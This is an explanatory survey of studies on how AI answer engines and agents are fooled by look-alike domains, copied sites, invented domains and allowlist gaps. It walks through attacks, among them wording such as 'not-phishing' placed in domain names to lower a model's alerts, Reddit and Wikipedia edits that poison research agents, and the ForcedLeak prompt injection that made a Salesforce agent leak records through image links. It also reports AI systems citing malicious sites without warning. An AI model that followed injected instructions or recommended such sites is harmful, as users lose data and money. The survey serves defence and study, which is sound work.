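In September 2026, Chiba and colleagues measured how much a claim of safety inside a domain name changes a model's verdict, using five open-weight models. They misspelled the names of 64 brands, mostly technology companies, and added "developer-test" to each, a phrase that either a genuine test site or an impostor could use. For example.com, this would give something like exampel-developer-test.com. They then added one more term, either just before .com or as a subdomain.

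Adding words to a name makes it longer and stranger, which could affect the verdict regardless of what the words mean. The researchers therefore gave each claim a matched control with the same number of characters and hyphens. The control for "not-phishing" was "not-archived", which also starts with "not" but is unrelated to security. The model judged the two names in separate requests, with everything else the same.

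In one setting, Llama 3.3 70B raised alerts for "not-phishing" 73.4 percentage points less often than for "daily-record", a neutral label of equal length. This reduction disappeared in the comparison with "not-archived", which drew slightly fewer alerts than "not-phishing". Comparing only with the neutral label would have suggested that denying phishing caused the drop, when any "not" phrase might have caused it.

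There were ten claims. Five denied a risk, such as "not-malware", and five were endorsements, such as "official" or "verified". With the controls, neutral labels, base name and official domain, that made 54 names per brand. The researchers also varied the prompt in 18 ways and asked everything twice, which gives

5 models × 64 brands × 18 prompts × 54 names × 2 rounds = 622,080 judgements.

For each brand *b*, let *a_b* be the share of judgements that raised an alert, over five terms and two rounds. The measured gap is the average difference across brands, in percentage points:

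Δ = (100/64) Σ_b [*a_b*(control) − *a_b*(claim)].

A positive Δ means that the claims suppressed alerts. The table shows four cases, which all use the same task wording and place the added term just before .com.

| Model | Official domain supplied? | Claims | Alerts, controls | Alerts, claims | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Risk denials | 90.2% | 44.8% | 45.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Risk denials | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
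| Gemma 3 27B | No | Risk denials | 88.1% | 55.5% | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Endorsements | 32.3% | 98.0% | −65.6 |

The first row is the most worrying for a source gate because the denials halved the model's alerts even though the prompt named the brand and its official domain, which was enough to show that the two names differed. On simpler material, the model had flagged every base name and none of the official domains, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Most of the effect came from particular terms, with "not-impersonating" reducing alerts by 92.2 points and "not-phishing" by 16.4.

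Risk denials had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B when it was given the official domain. The gaps they produced stayed between 0 and 1.4 points across all task wordings and both positions. In the case shown in the table, the model flagged every constructed name and accepted every official one, as an exact comparison would. When it wasn't given the official domain, it lost about a third of its alerts to the denials.

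Reassuring words in an address could make a model more likely to flag it. When Llama had no reference, endorsements like "official" and "verified" raised the share of names it flagged from about a third to nearly all. Risk denials also increased gpt-oss-20b's alerts by 28.4 points in one setting. An attacker would need to know the model, and preferably the prompt, to choose the right words, but subdomains are free, so the attacker can try several.

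The researchers also gave the models the name in separate labelled parts. This removed Llama's gap for subdomains and cut its gap in the table from 45.3 points to 19.8, but it widened the corresponding gap for Gemma 3 12B from 23.8 points to 51.9. On this evidence, clearer structure does not help every model.

None of these models was at the frontier in September 2026. The experiment also had only one genuine domain per brand, so a model could score perfectly by flagging every other domain. In practice, that model would reject many sites the brand owns.

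### What models remember about who owns a domain

A model without a supplied reference has to rely on memory, which is fairly good for the most familiar domains. Chiba and colleagues asked their five models for the official domains of the 64 brands, and each model got between 54 and 61 right. But companies own many other domains, and some look like an attacker's, such as Google's google2.com and google-web.com.

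Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked two Gemini and two Claude models to list from memory 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 82% correct, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 54%. The latter scored perfectly on some well-known brands but made up domains, such as fastly-cdn.net, for smaller ones.

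Checking a given domain was harder. The researchers asked whether a particular domain belonged to a particular brand, yes or no, and scored the answers with a measure called F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the brand's domains that receive a "yes":

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

When models answered from memory, none had an average F1 above 0.37 across the brands, because recall was low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.947 but a recall of only 0.114, for an F1 of 0.20. Its answer was "no" for almost every domain, including 89% of those the brands owned.

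Erring toward rejection is safer for a source gate, because it keeps impostors out even though it also blocks many genuine sites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted about 0.5% of the domains that did not belong to the brand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4%. But some of the domains tested were popular sites with no connection to the brand, which are much easier to reject than a good look-alike.

Access to WHOIS, the public registration records of domains, raised the best F1 score to 0.86, or 0.87 with web search added. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 1,203 domains that belonged to the brands and one that did not, but rejected 295 genuine ones. Web search alone gave mixed results, partly because the search tool often failed. The gain from WHOIS is probably somewhat overstated, because Mashood and Nabeel had used the same kind of record to decide which domains belonged to each brand.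 WHOIS would help much less where a privacy service hides the owner's name.

Ordinary users ask models where to log in. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test with 50 brands, in which a model gave 131 host names and 34% of them were not under the brand's control. Nearly 30% of the host names were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, so an attacker might have been able to take them over. Another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. The model was GPT-4.1, according to ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs as Scammers Exploit AI* (2025).

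Unit 42, the group that described phantom squatting, found the same problem in a larger study. It put 685,339 queries about 913 brands to two models in various configurations. The answers contained 2.1 million addresses and led the group to about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered yet. More than 13,000 of the addresses, about 0.6%, were confirmed as malicious. Anyone who asks a model for an official site and opens the address it gives also relies on the model's memory.

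### How code and a model judge the same name

An exact allowlist and a language model can treat the same address quite differently. The allowlist checks only whether a name is on the list, so the meaning of the words in a label has no effect. Adding "not-phishing" to exampel.test produces another name that is not on the list, and the allowlist still rejects it.

A model reads an address as tokens, pieces of text that often cover several letters, and nothing forces it to compare two names letter by letter. It draws on whatever seems relevant, including the official domain in the prompt, its memory of the brand and the attacker's own words. It can therefore recognise a suspicious name that nobody has listed, but wording such as "not-impersonating" can also change its verdict. The same input may also produce different verdicts. In the study of self-claims, the two rounds disagreed on 0.4% to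 6.1% of names, depending on the model, at the setting meant to minimise random variation.

Small error rates matter because the attacker can try again. Suppose a model wrongly accepts each deceptive name with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* names gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05 and 50 subdomains, this comes to 92%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but an attacker who learns which words work can do better than random attempts. With a correct list of exact names, *p* is zero for every name not on it, so extra attempts don't help the attacker.

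The allowlist code does not check who owns a domain, however. If the list contains only google.com, the code will refuse google-web.com until someone finds out that Google owns both and adds the second. A model can suggest the entry, but on the evidence from WHOIS, a registration record is a better basis for accepting it.

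## How does a copied site come to be retrieved and cited?

A copied site usually gets into an answer through search, but a model can also produce its address from memory. The system then has to choose the copy, accept its claims and link to it. Systems have done all three in experiments and in live shopping answers, and this seems to happen most easily when the genuine site is new, obscure or gone. There appears to be no documented case of a chatbot citing a hijacked academic journal or one of the Doppelganger campaign's copies of newspapers.

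### Four steps to a citation

Suppose an attacker has copied example.com to exampel.test. The copy has to complete four steps:

1. Be indexed or named. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, finds exampel.test and stores it, or the model writes the address itself.
2. Be selected. The page ranks among the top results for one of the model's queries.
3. Be believed. The model uses the page's claims, even if the genuine site is in its context too.
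4. Be cited. The system attaches the page's address to the answer.

For a copy found through search, these steps divide Mochizuki and Noguchi's two conditions, retrieval and generation, into smaller parts. A copy that fails at any step gets no citation, so the chances multiply:

P(citation) = P(indexed) × P(selected | indexed) × P(believed | selected) × P(cited | believed).

If each factor is 50%, the copy is cited about 6% of the time. An attacker can work on whichever factor is lowest. Choosing a subject that few other sites cover makes selection easier, and falsely claiming to be the official site may help with belief. In practice, a system may also cite a page without believing it, to warn the user.

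### An official site and its imitation

For *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) put an "official" site about an invented subject at www.hsfaisz.com and, about three weeks later, an imitation at www.hsfaisz.org. The imitation could reuse the original's text and images but had to mimic its design rather than copy it. The researchers built both sites in WordPress and did nothing to improve their search rankings.

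The imitation had "(Official Website)" in its title, described itself as the only reliable source on the subject, and called the original .com site untrustworthy. It also reversed some facts so that the researchers could tell which site an answer had used. For example, a fictional species called Taisuratopia was "Least Concern" on the .com site and "Critically Endangered" on the .org imitation.

The researchers then asked about the subject on Perplexity, an answer engine that lets users choose the underlying model. They tried eight settings, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perplexity's own Sonar models. All eight identified the imitation as the authentic source and warned about the real site. Six used only the imitation's content, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 considered both sites.

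The conditions behind this result were very favourable to the attacker. The subject did not exist, so the models had learned nothing about it in training, and no press coverage or encyclopedia article contradicted the imitation. The official site had only a three-week head start and no reputation. A bank or newspaper would have years of links from other sites, which help it in search rankings. Luo and colleagues describe the danger as one for newly introduced content, such as a new database or cryptocurrency platform.

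The eight settings were also far from independent. They all used one platform, presumably with the same search index, and the same pair of sites. The experiment had no version without the false claims, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the title or the search ranking. The imitation also included text telling readers not to share data from other sites, which is close to an instruction, so the test may partly have measured prompt injection. The models date from about the end of 2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

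For ethical reasons, every page carried an image warning that the site was only a demonstration. A human visitor would have seen the warning, but a system that extracts only a page's text would not have captured it, which probably made the system easier to deceive.

### Documentation for an invented service

In a second case study, the same researchers invented a cryptocurrency platform called V50TAIS and published documentation for its API, the interface other programs would use to access it. The site advertised more than a million active users and 200 partners. Its code samples were written to send the user's private API key, which works like a password, to the platform's server. The researchers never built that server, so no keys could be stolen.

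In all eight settings, Perplexity reproduced the code exactly, raised no safety concern, and told users to replace the placeholder with their own key. Luo and colleagues conclude that answer engines lack scepticism about their sources.

The code is weak evidence for that, because many legitimate APIs also involve sending a key to the service that issued it. The danger depends on who runs the server, which can't be determined from the code. The platform's absence from other sites was a better warning sign, since a platform with a million users should have left some trace there. V50TAIS also had no genuine counterpart, so the case shows that a model will accept an unknown source, but not that it will prefer a copy to the original.

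A real attacker can supply the missing traces. Netcraft found a fake interface to the Solana blockchain that routed developers' transactions to the attacker's wallet. To promote it, the attacker published tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, some under GitHub accounts with detailed profiles. At least five people copied the malicious code into their own public projects, and some of those projects showed signs of being written with AI coding tools. It is unclear whether a model played any part in the copying and, if so, whether it had learned the code in training or found it through search.

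Luo and colleagues report that a developer lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after running code from ChatGPT that sent a private key to a fake Solana API site.

### Known malicious sites in seven answer engines

The main part of the study measured how often answer engines found and cited sites already known to be malicious. The researchers started with about 24,000 addresses from three threat databases, kept the sites that still worked and had valid certificates, checked those by hand, and drew a random sample of 100.

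GPT-4o then read each site's title, headings and metadata and produced five keywords, such as "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode". The researchers entered each set of keywords into seven engines and recorded whether any malicious site appeared. The table gives counts out of 100 queries. An answer counts as having a warning if it cautioned the user about the site or clearly identified the genuine one.

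| Engine | Malicious site among the pages consulted | Malicious site cited | Cited without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 61 | 21 | 12 |
| Grok | 69 | 48 | 41 |
| Perplexity Pro | 43 | 35 | 26 |
| TextCortex | 51 | 40 | 34 |
| Copilot | Not shown to users | 26 | 14 |
| Doubao | 41 | 31 | 10 |
| Kimi | 46 | 36 | 32 |

Across all 700 queries, 48% of responses included a malicious site somewhere (the study's text gives 47%), 34% cited one, and 24% did so without a warning.

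The engines failed at different steps. ChatGPT Search retrieved malicious sites more often than Perplexity Pro but cited them less often. ChatGPT cited 13.2% of the malicious URLs it retrieved, and Perplexity cited 70.7%. Better search filtering would therefore have helped ChatGPT most, while Perplexity also needed to select its citations more strictly. Doubao cited malicious sites in its answers to 31 queries but included a warning in 21 of those answers.

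The researchers also had GPT-4o turn the keywords into ordinary questions, and concluded that natural language generally led to safer results. Their figures only partly support this. The number of responses with a malicious site fell from 337 to 307, but the number that cited one without a warning fell only from 169 to 165. ChatGPT's count fell from 12 to 5, while Kimi's rose from 32 to 40.

Asking ChatGPT about a malicious site's address often led it to cite the site. In 53 tests, the researchers gave it the address of a malicious site that it had previously consulted but not cited. It cited the site in 34 of those tests, 18 times without a warning. A user who notices a strange address in the source list and asks the engine about it could therefore get a summary of the malicious page.

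These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users see a copied site. The keywords came from the malicious pages, which made those pages unusually likely to match. The sample could also include malware, gambling and piracy sites that did not imitate anyone. The results are more useful for comparing the steps than for measuring overall risk. The engines have also changed a great deal since these tests.

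### Fake shops in live answers

Tests with more natural questions give much lower rates. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. About 50 of the 2,905 responses (1.7%) contained malicious links. Netcraft's questions and brands differ too much from those of Luo and colleagues for a comparison to show whether the engines have improved.

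Chatbots did worse on shopping questions. The November 2026 test that Landymore reported, run by the company Podqi, covered 151 brands. It included 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Among the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. "Risky" included sellers of knockoff products, so copied sites must have appeared in a smaller share of answers.

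Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky shops. A shopper may not know whether a brand has a separate site for their country, and a model may have little information either. An attacker who registers the brand's name with a country or city added can supply a convincing answer.

National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, lists clones of two retailers' websites, Dunelm and Russell & Bromley, in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. The clones take payment for goods that never arrive. Their domains include duneilmuk.com, which misspells Dunelm, and russellandbromleylondon.com, which adds a word to the retailer's name. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that supplied the data, found that AI recommendations were sending the clones hundreds of visitors a day.

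TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) gives a likely reason for the success of the Russell & Bromley clones. The company went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so the brand no longer had its own official website. People kept searching for the brand, and the clones had no original to outrank. The invented subject in the paired-site experiment was in a similar position, because its official site had almost no standing. However, Dunelm was also cloned successfully, even though it still has an official website.

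National Trading Standards attributes the problem to criminals "poisoning" the models' training data. It cites research in which a small number of malicious documents planted a hidden weakness in a model, but that research does not show that anyone did this for these shops. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the clones through live search. If so, removing a clone from the search index should stop new citations fairly quickly, whereas a false association learned in training could last until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

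### Phantom squatting

Phantom squatting exploits nonexistent domains that language models generate. An attacker asks models realistic questions about a brand, such as where to find its billing portal, and notes any nonexistent domains in the replies. The attacker registers one that keeps recurring and puts a copy of the brand's site there. When a user later asks a similar question, the reply may include the same domain, which now leads to the copy.

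The attacker does not need to rank in search results. Barring the model from fetching addresses it invents blocks only part of this attack, because the model can still show such an address to a user, who may click on it.

Unit 42 tested two small, low-cost models, released in April and June 2025, at three levels of randomness. About 37% of the 2.1 million addresses the models produced did not lead to a working site. The rate was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. By randomness setting, it was highest at the most random (43.1%) and still 34.6% at the most predictable. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke invented addresses, for example by assuming that a particular portal existed, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer.

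The published count of about 250,000 invented, unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's breakdown of the 809,455 non-working addresses. About half had an invented path on a registered domain, and 39.5% had an invented subdomain of one. Neither gives an attacker a new domain to register. Only 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, were on unregistered domains. If the breakdown is right, there are at most about 88,000 different unregistered domains, which would still leave attackers plenty of choice.

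The evidence of real attacks consists of six cases. In one, the models produced addresses on March 8, 2026 under a domain that resembled the one used by a national postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered the domain 23 days later, on March 31, and installed a phishing kit that continually copied listings from the genuine shop. In another, an attacker registered an invented domain 51 days after the models produced it and used it to offer a malicious Android app in the postal service's design. For two betting brands and a European bank, the gaps were 45, 40 and 35 days.

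In the sixth case, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on April 1, 2025, 11 months before, rather than after, Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 sees this as a sign that attackers and models arrive at the same names independently. That is plausible, since adding "login" or "business" to a brand is an obvious choice, but it also weakens the other five cases, because those attackers may never have asked a model for a domain. The attacker in the postal marketplace case did use an AI coding assistant to build the phishing kit, but that does not show how they chose the name.

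A stronger test would compare how often criminals register domains that models invent with how often they register similar names that models do not produce. Unit 42 gives no such comparison and traces no victim back to a chatbot's answer. The lead times do show that a brand could sometimes find a dangerous name and register it first. If a model invents a domain that a criminal owns, it can send users there even if the criminal did not get the name from a model.

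In its earlier login test, which used ordinary questions, Netcraft found openings for an attacker but no active phishing sites. It did find one in a live product, Perplexity, which was asked for the login page of the US bank Wells Fargo and put a copy of the bank's site first, above the real one. The copy was on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so its registrable domain was google.com. An allowlist that included google.com and its subdomains would have accepted it.

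### The Doppelganger newspapers

Doppelganger is the best-known campaign of copied news sites. In *Doppelganger*, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) described its first months for EU DisinfoLab, a group that investigates disinformation. Between May and September 2022, the campaign's operators bought more than 50 domains imitating 17 news organisations, including Bild, Der Spiegel and The Guardian. They often kept the publisher's name and changed the domain ending, as in spiegel.ltd. The pages reproduced the publishers' designs, and links on a fake Guardian page led to the real newspaper's site. About 80 false articles, videos and polls promoted Russian positions on the war in Ukraine.

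The campaign later grew. The German Federal Foreign Office analysed its German-language activity up to May 2024 and found hundreds of thousands of automated accounts on X. Their posts often linked to articles on cloned or invented news sites. The original investigators had not attributed the campaign to anyone, but US Cyber Command's *Russian Disinformation Campaign “DoppelGänger” Unmasked* (2024) names two Russian organisations, Social Design Agency and Structura National Technologies.

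How the operators hid these pages may explain why no chatbot is known to have cited them. Only specific links led to the false articles, and most other addresses on the fake domains sent visitors to the genuine newspaper. The German articles were also visible only from Germany, while visitors from elsewhere saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm. A search crawler that started at the home page, or connected from another country, would have found no false article to index.

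This concealment made sense because the operators brought in readers through advertisements and social media posts. Operators who wanted chatbots to cite their sites would have to let crawlers in, which would also make the sites easier for investigators to find. Alaphilippe and colleagues judged the early campaign a failure even with human readers, since most of its engagement came from fake accounts.

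Chatbots have cited fake news sites that invent a local newspaper instead of copying a real one. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts. The chatbots repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time, often citing fake local news sites as reliable.

The problem still existed in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive congressional races. About half the responses (19) cited a network of sites that looked like local newspapers and promoted Democratic candidates. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. An invented newspaper doesn't have to compete with an original in search results, and it can publish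 on narrow local subjects that few other sites cover.

Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that generative search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of individual news stories. A system can therefore find the right text and still credit the wrong site. This is not evidence of an attack, since syndication is usually legitimate.

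### Hijacked journals

A hijacked journal is a fraudulent imitation of an academic journal, set up to collect publication fees from authors. Abalkina (2025), in *Journal hijacking*, explains that the fraudsters copy the journal's title, its ISSN (the number that identifies a periodical) and other descriptive data. One method is to create a second website and present it as the journal's own. Researchers first documented the practice around 2011, and hundreds of journals have been hijacked since.

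Chatbots are poor at spotting these copies. In *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) tested seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 31 hijacked medical journals and their genuine versions. None could reliably tell which was which, although Copilot did best. The researchers warn that chatbots "may inadvertently promote" hijacked journals. Their test measured recognition, however, and a chatbot that cannot recognise a copy will cite it only if the copy appears in its search results.

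If a chatbot did cite a paper from a copied journal site, the error could be hard to notice. The paper might have real authors and even sound research, but the genuine journal would never have reviewed it. A source gate that checks the journal's title or ISSN would accept the paper, because the fraudsters copied both. An exact list of journal domains would reject a copy at a different domain, provided the list had the right address for each journal.

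## How can a domain on the list deliver hostile content?

An allowlist entry approves a domain name, so anyone who controls some of the content under that name can get past the check without a look-alike. An attacker can buy the domain after its owner lets it lapse, post on a site that accepts contributions, register a subdomain with a listed hosting service, or get into a neglected part of a genuine site. All four routes have worked at least once, though only some are known to have put false claims into AI answers.

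Suppose the list contains example.com and a system fetches a page from events.example.com. Several things determine what text comes back, and the allowlist examines none of them:

| What determines the text | Who normally controls it | How an outsider can take control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of example.com | The publisher | Buy the name after it lapses |
| Domain record for events.example.com | The publisher's technical staff | Claim an abandoned hosting account that the record still points to |
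| Hosting account | The publisher, or any customer of a hosting service | Open an account |
| The page itself | Editors, staff or users | Post, edit, upload a file or break in |

Comparing labels correctly gives the same result before and after each of these changes.

### Expired domains and ForcedLeak

A domain registration lasts for a fixed term. If the owner does not renew it, the registry eventually deletes it and anyone can register the name. Old links from other sites then lead to the new owner's pages, and nothing removes the name from other people's allowlists.

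In 2025 the security company Noma found an entry of this kind at Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform lets businesses build AI agents that work with customer records. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak. The Hacker News describes five steps:

1. The attacker fills in a public form that a company uses to collect details of potential customers, and puts instructions for the agent in the description field.
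2. An employee asks Agentforce about the new entry.
3. The agent follows the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's.
4. It looks up sensitive information about other potential customers, such as their email addresses.
5. It adds an image to its reply, with the stolen data in the image's web address. Loading the image sends the data to the attacker's server.

The last step should have failed, because Salesforce told browsers to load images only from listed hosts. But the list still included `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` after that domain had expired, as the software developer Simon Willison points out in *ForcedLeak*. Noma's researchers registered the domain for about $5 and received the data there.

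ForcedLeak was a way to get data out of Salesforce. The hostile instructions came in through the form, and the expired domain supplied no answers. There appears to be no documented case of a lapsed domain on an allowlist feeding false answers to an AI system.

The fault in the list would be the same, though. Somebody approved a domain because of who owned it, and the entry stayed after that owner gave the domain up. If my-salesforce-cms.com had been on a retrieval allowlist, its new owner could have published false product documentation there, and the filter would have accepted every page. The pages would still have needed to appear in search results, but links left over from the old site might have helped.

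Salesforce regained control of the domain, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The company also corrected its list and introduced Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from sending output to unapproved addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to July 28, 2025 and the new control to September 8. Trusted URLs is itself an allowlist, so it would also have accepted the expired domain if someone had copied the old entry into it. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, Noma says the new controls ensure that trusted domains "are appropriately maintained", though someone still has to do that maintenance.

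A program can do much of the checking for lapsed or sold domains with WHOIS records. It can look for a status showing that the registry is about to delete the name, or for a creation date later than the day the domain was added to the list, which means that someone has registered the name afresh. An approaching expiry date is a poor warning sign, since many registrations renew automatically at the last moment. A domain sold without lapsing keeps its creation date, but a change in the owner's name would reveal the sale if the record names the owner.

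A script can check a hundred domains every day with almost no effort, but a person has to investigate the alerts to find out whether a new owner is a legitimate successor. If the operator suspends the entry in the meantime, the system loses that source. Long lists need these checks more than short ones. If each of 100 domains independently had a 1% chance of lapsing in a given year, the chance that at least one lapsed would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 1% is illustrative, and the rate would be much lower for a list of national newspapers and health agencies.

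### Open publishing and the Stoner experiment

Some trusted sites let almost anyone add text. Security researcher Ron Stoner tested this with 6 Nimmt!, a card game that, as far as Stoner knew, had no world championship. Stoner registered 6nimmt.com and posted a press release, written by a language model, claiming that Stoner had won the title in Munich in January 2025. Stoner then added a paragraph about the supposed victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the new site. The domain cost about $12, and the work took about twenty minutes.

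Several AI systems named Stoner when asked who the world champion was. The write-up shows three answers as screenshots and refers to the systems only as "multiple frontier LLMs". It gives no dates for the answers, so it is unclear how long the systems kept repeating the claim. The Wikipedia edit lasted from early 2025 until minutes after Stoner published the account in 2026, so the article itself could have misled them for no longer than that.

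Stoner calls the method circular citation. The Wikipedia article and the press release seem to confirm each other, but Stoner wrote both. The question was also easy to exploit, because it had no true answer to compete with the false one and, by Stoner's estimate, only about ten meaningful sources covered the subject.

The Wikipedia edit may not have been necessary. In *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News discussion of the experiment, Willison recalls naming a whale "Teresa T" in September 2024 with just a blog post and a YouTube caption. Search-enabled models repeated the name for a few weeks. Stoner didn't test the press release without the edit, so the experiment can't show how much Wikipedia added.

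With an allowlist, however, the edit matters a great deal, because a list that included Wikipedia would have blocked 6nimmt.com but allowed the Wikipedia paragraph based on it. The model could then have cited Wikipedia for the championship without being able to open the press release and see how weak the evidence was.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how far one contribution can spread. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, programs that run many searches and write a long report with citations. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-editable page, such as a Reddit thread, that the agent had retrieved most often, and added about 13 words promoting something invented. In one case, they promoted a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca, and an agent's report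 then described it as "highly recommended". The researchers altered the search results before they reached the agent, so they published nothing false on the live web.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the added text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
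| Report named it, counting only runs that received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The third row is the first row multiplied by the last. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 gives 0.307. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, one of the researchers says that 13 words can produce spam "pretty consistently". That seems a little strong for overall rates of 22% to 37%, although they are still a lot of influence for one sentence.

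A search result contains only about 25 words from each page, so 13 added words stand out. The researchers therefore also added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads. The added text made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on it named the invented item. Some subjects were harder to manipulate. An invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in no more than 30% of the exposed reports from any agent, and in none of STORM's.

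Some conditions favoured the attacker, who could choose pages from the agents' own search records and did not have to get past moderators. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Zhang and colleagues could not ethically attack commercial systems, but they counted the citations those systems normally produce. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research, so exposure to this attack probably differs greatly between products.

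Allowing one Reddit community instead of the whole site does little to keep out hostile content, because strangers can post in that community too. Blocking a user-content site entirely does remove the risk from that site. When the researchers blocked eight such platforms in Co-STORM, the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and its citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. An automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. According to the study's abstract, blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the measured loss is tiny. The researchers argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses what first-hand accounts add. Losing those accounts would matter more for a question about cancelling a broadband contract than for one about drug doses.

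Wikipedia stores every version of an article with its date, so a system could keep Wikipedia on its list and reduce the risk by ignoring text added in the past month, though it would miss recent news. A month's delay would not have stopped Stoner's edit, which survived for over a year. Zhang and colleagues mention a worse case on Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor's hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

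Stoner suggests looking for recent additions that cite only one outside source, whose domain is about as new as the edit. This check would probably have caught the championship edit. An attacker could avoid it by buying an older domain from its owner, and it would sometimes flag genuine additions about new organisations.

Publishers with editors can also print an outsider's material. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes an influence operation from Iran, disclosed by OpenAI, that used ChatGPT and seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in real online media. The articles appeared on the publishers' own sites, so checking the domain or its owner would have revealed nothing wrong. Page history would not help much either, because the false article is the original version. The case shows that such content can reach a trusted domain, but not that a chatbot cited it.

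### Shared hosting

A hosting service may give each customer a subdomain of the service's domain. Cloudflare, for example, hosts customers' sites under pages.dev. The main vendors' filters also apply each entry to its subdomains, so a developer who lists pages.dev to reach one useful site admits every other customer's site, including any created later.

*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), a report by the security company ZeroFox on fake customer-service numbers, warns of names in the form how-do-i-contact-BRAND.pages.dev. If pages.dev were on the list, an attacker would only need to open an account and choose such a name. The report does not show that a chatbot used one of these pages. The clearest case of a page on shared hosting appearing in an answer is still the copy of Wells Fargo's site on Google Sites, which Perplexity placed above the bank's real site.

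These two services need different remedies. For pages.dev, the developer can list the full host name of the one site required. Software can also catch the broad entry by rejecting any allowlist entry that appears on the list of public suffixes browser makers use, which includes pages.dev.

That test does not catch google.com, which is an ordinary registrable domain. Google Sites puts its customers' pages under sites.google.com, with the customer's chosen name in the path. Anthropic's tools do not accept an allowlist and a blocklist in the same request, so an operator cannot allow google.com and block only sites.google.com. To exclude those pages, the operator has to list each Google host the system needs, such as developers.google.com, and add new ones as they appear.

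Even a single host can contain both official pages and posts by users. Google's help pages and user forums are both on support.google.com and differ only in their paths. Allowlist entries that include a path work only in Anthropic's search tool, so an operator who also needs to fetch pages would have to filter out the forum pages in separate code or give up the help pages.

### Compromised sites and abandoned subdomains

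An attacker can sometimes publish on someone else's domain without breaking into a server. Suppose a company creates events.example.com for a conference and points its DNS record at an outside hosting service. After the conference, the company closes the hosting account but forgets to delete the DNS record. On some services, a stranger can then claim the abandoned address and decide what visitors to events.example.com see. The company still owns example.com, so monitoring that domain's registration would not reveal the takeover.

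Something like this may have happened to Nvidia. 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* reports that spammers put more than 62,000 AI-generated articles on events.nsv.nvidia.com, a site Nvidia seemed to have abandoned. The same operation published on domains belonging to Stanford, the broadcaster NPR and the US government, including es.vaccines.gov. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* describes the sites as hijacked, but neither article establishes how the spammers gained control.

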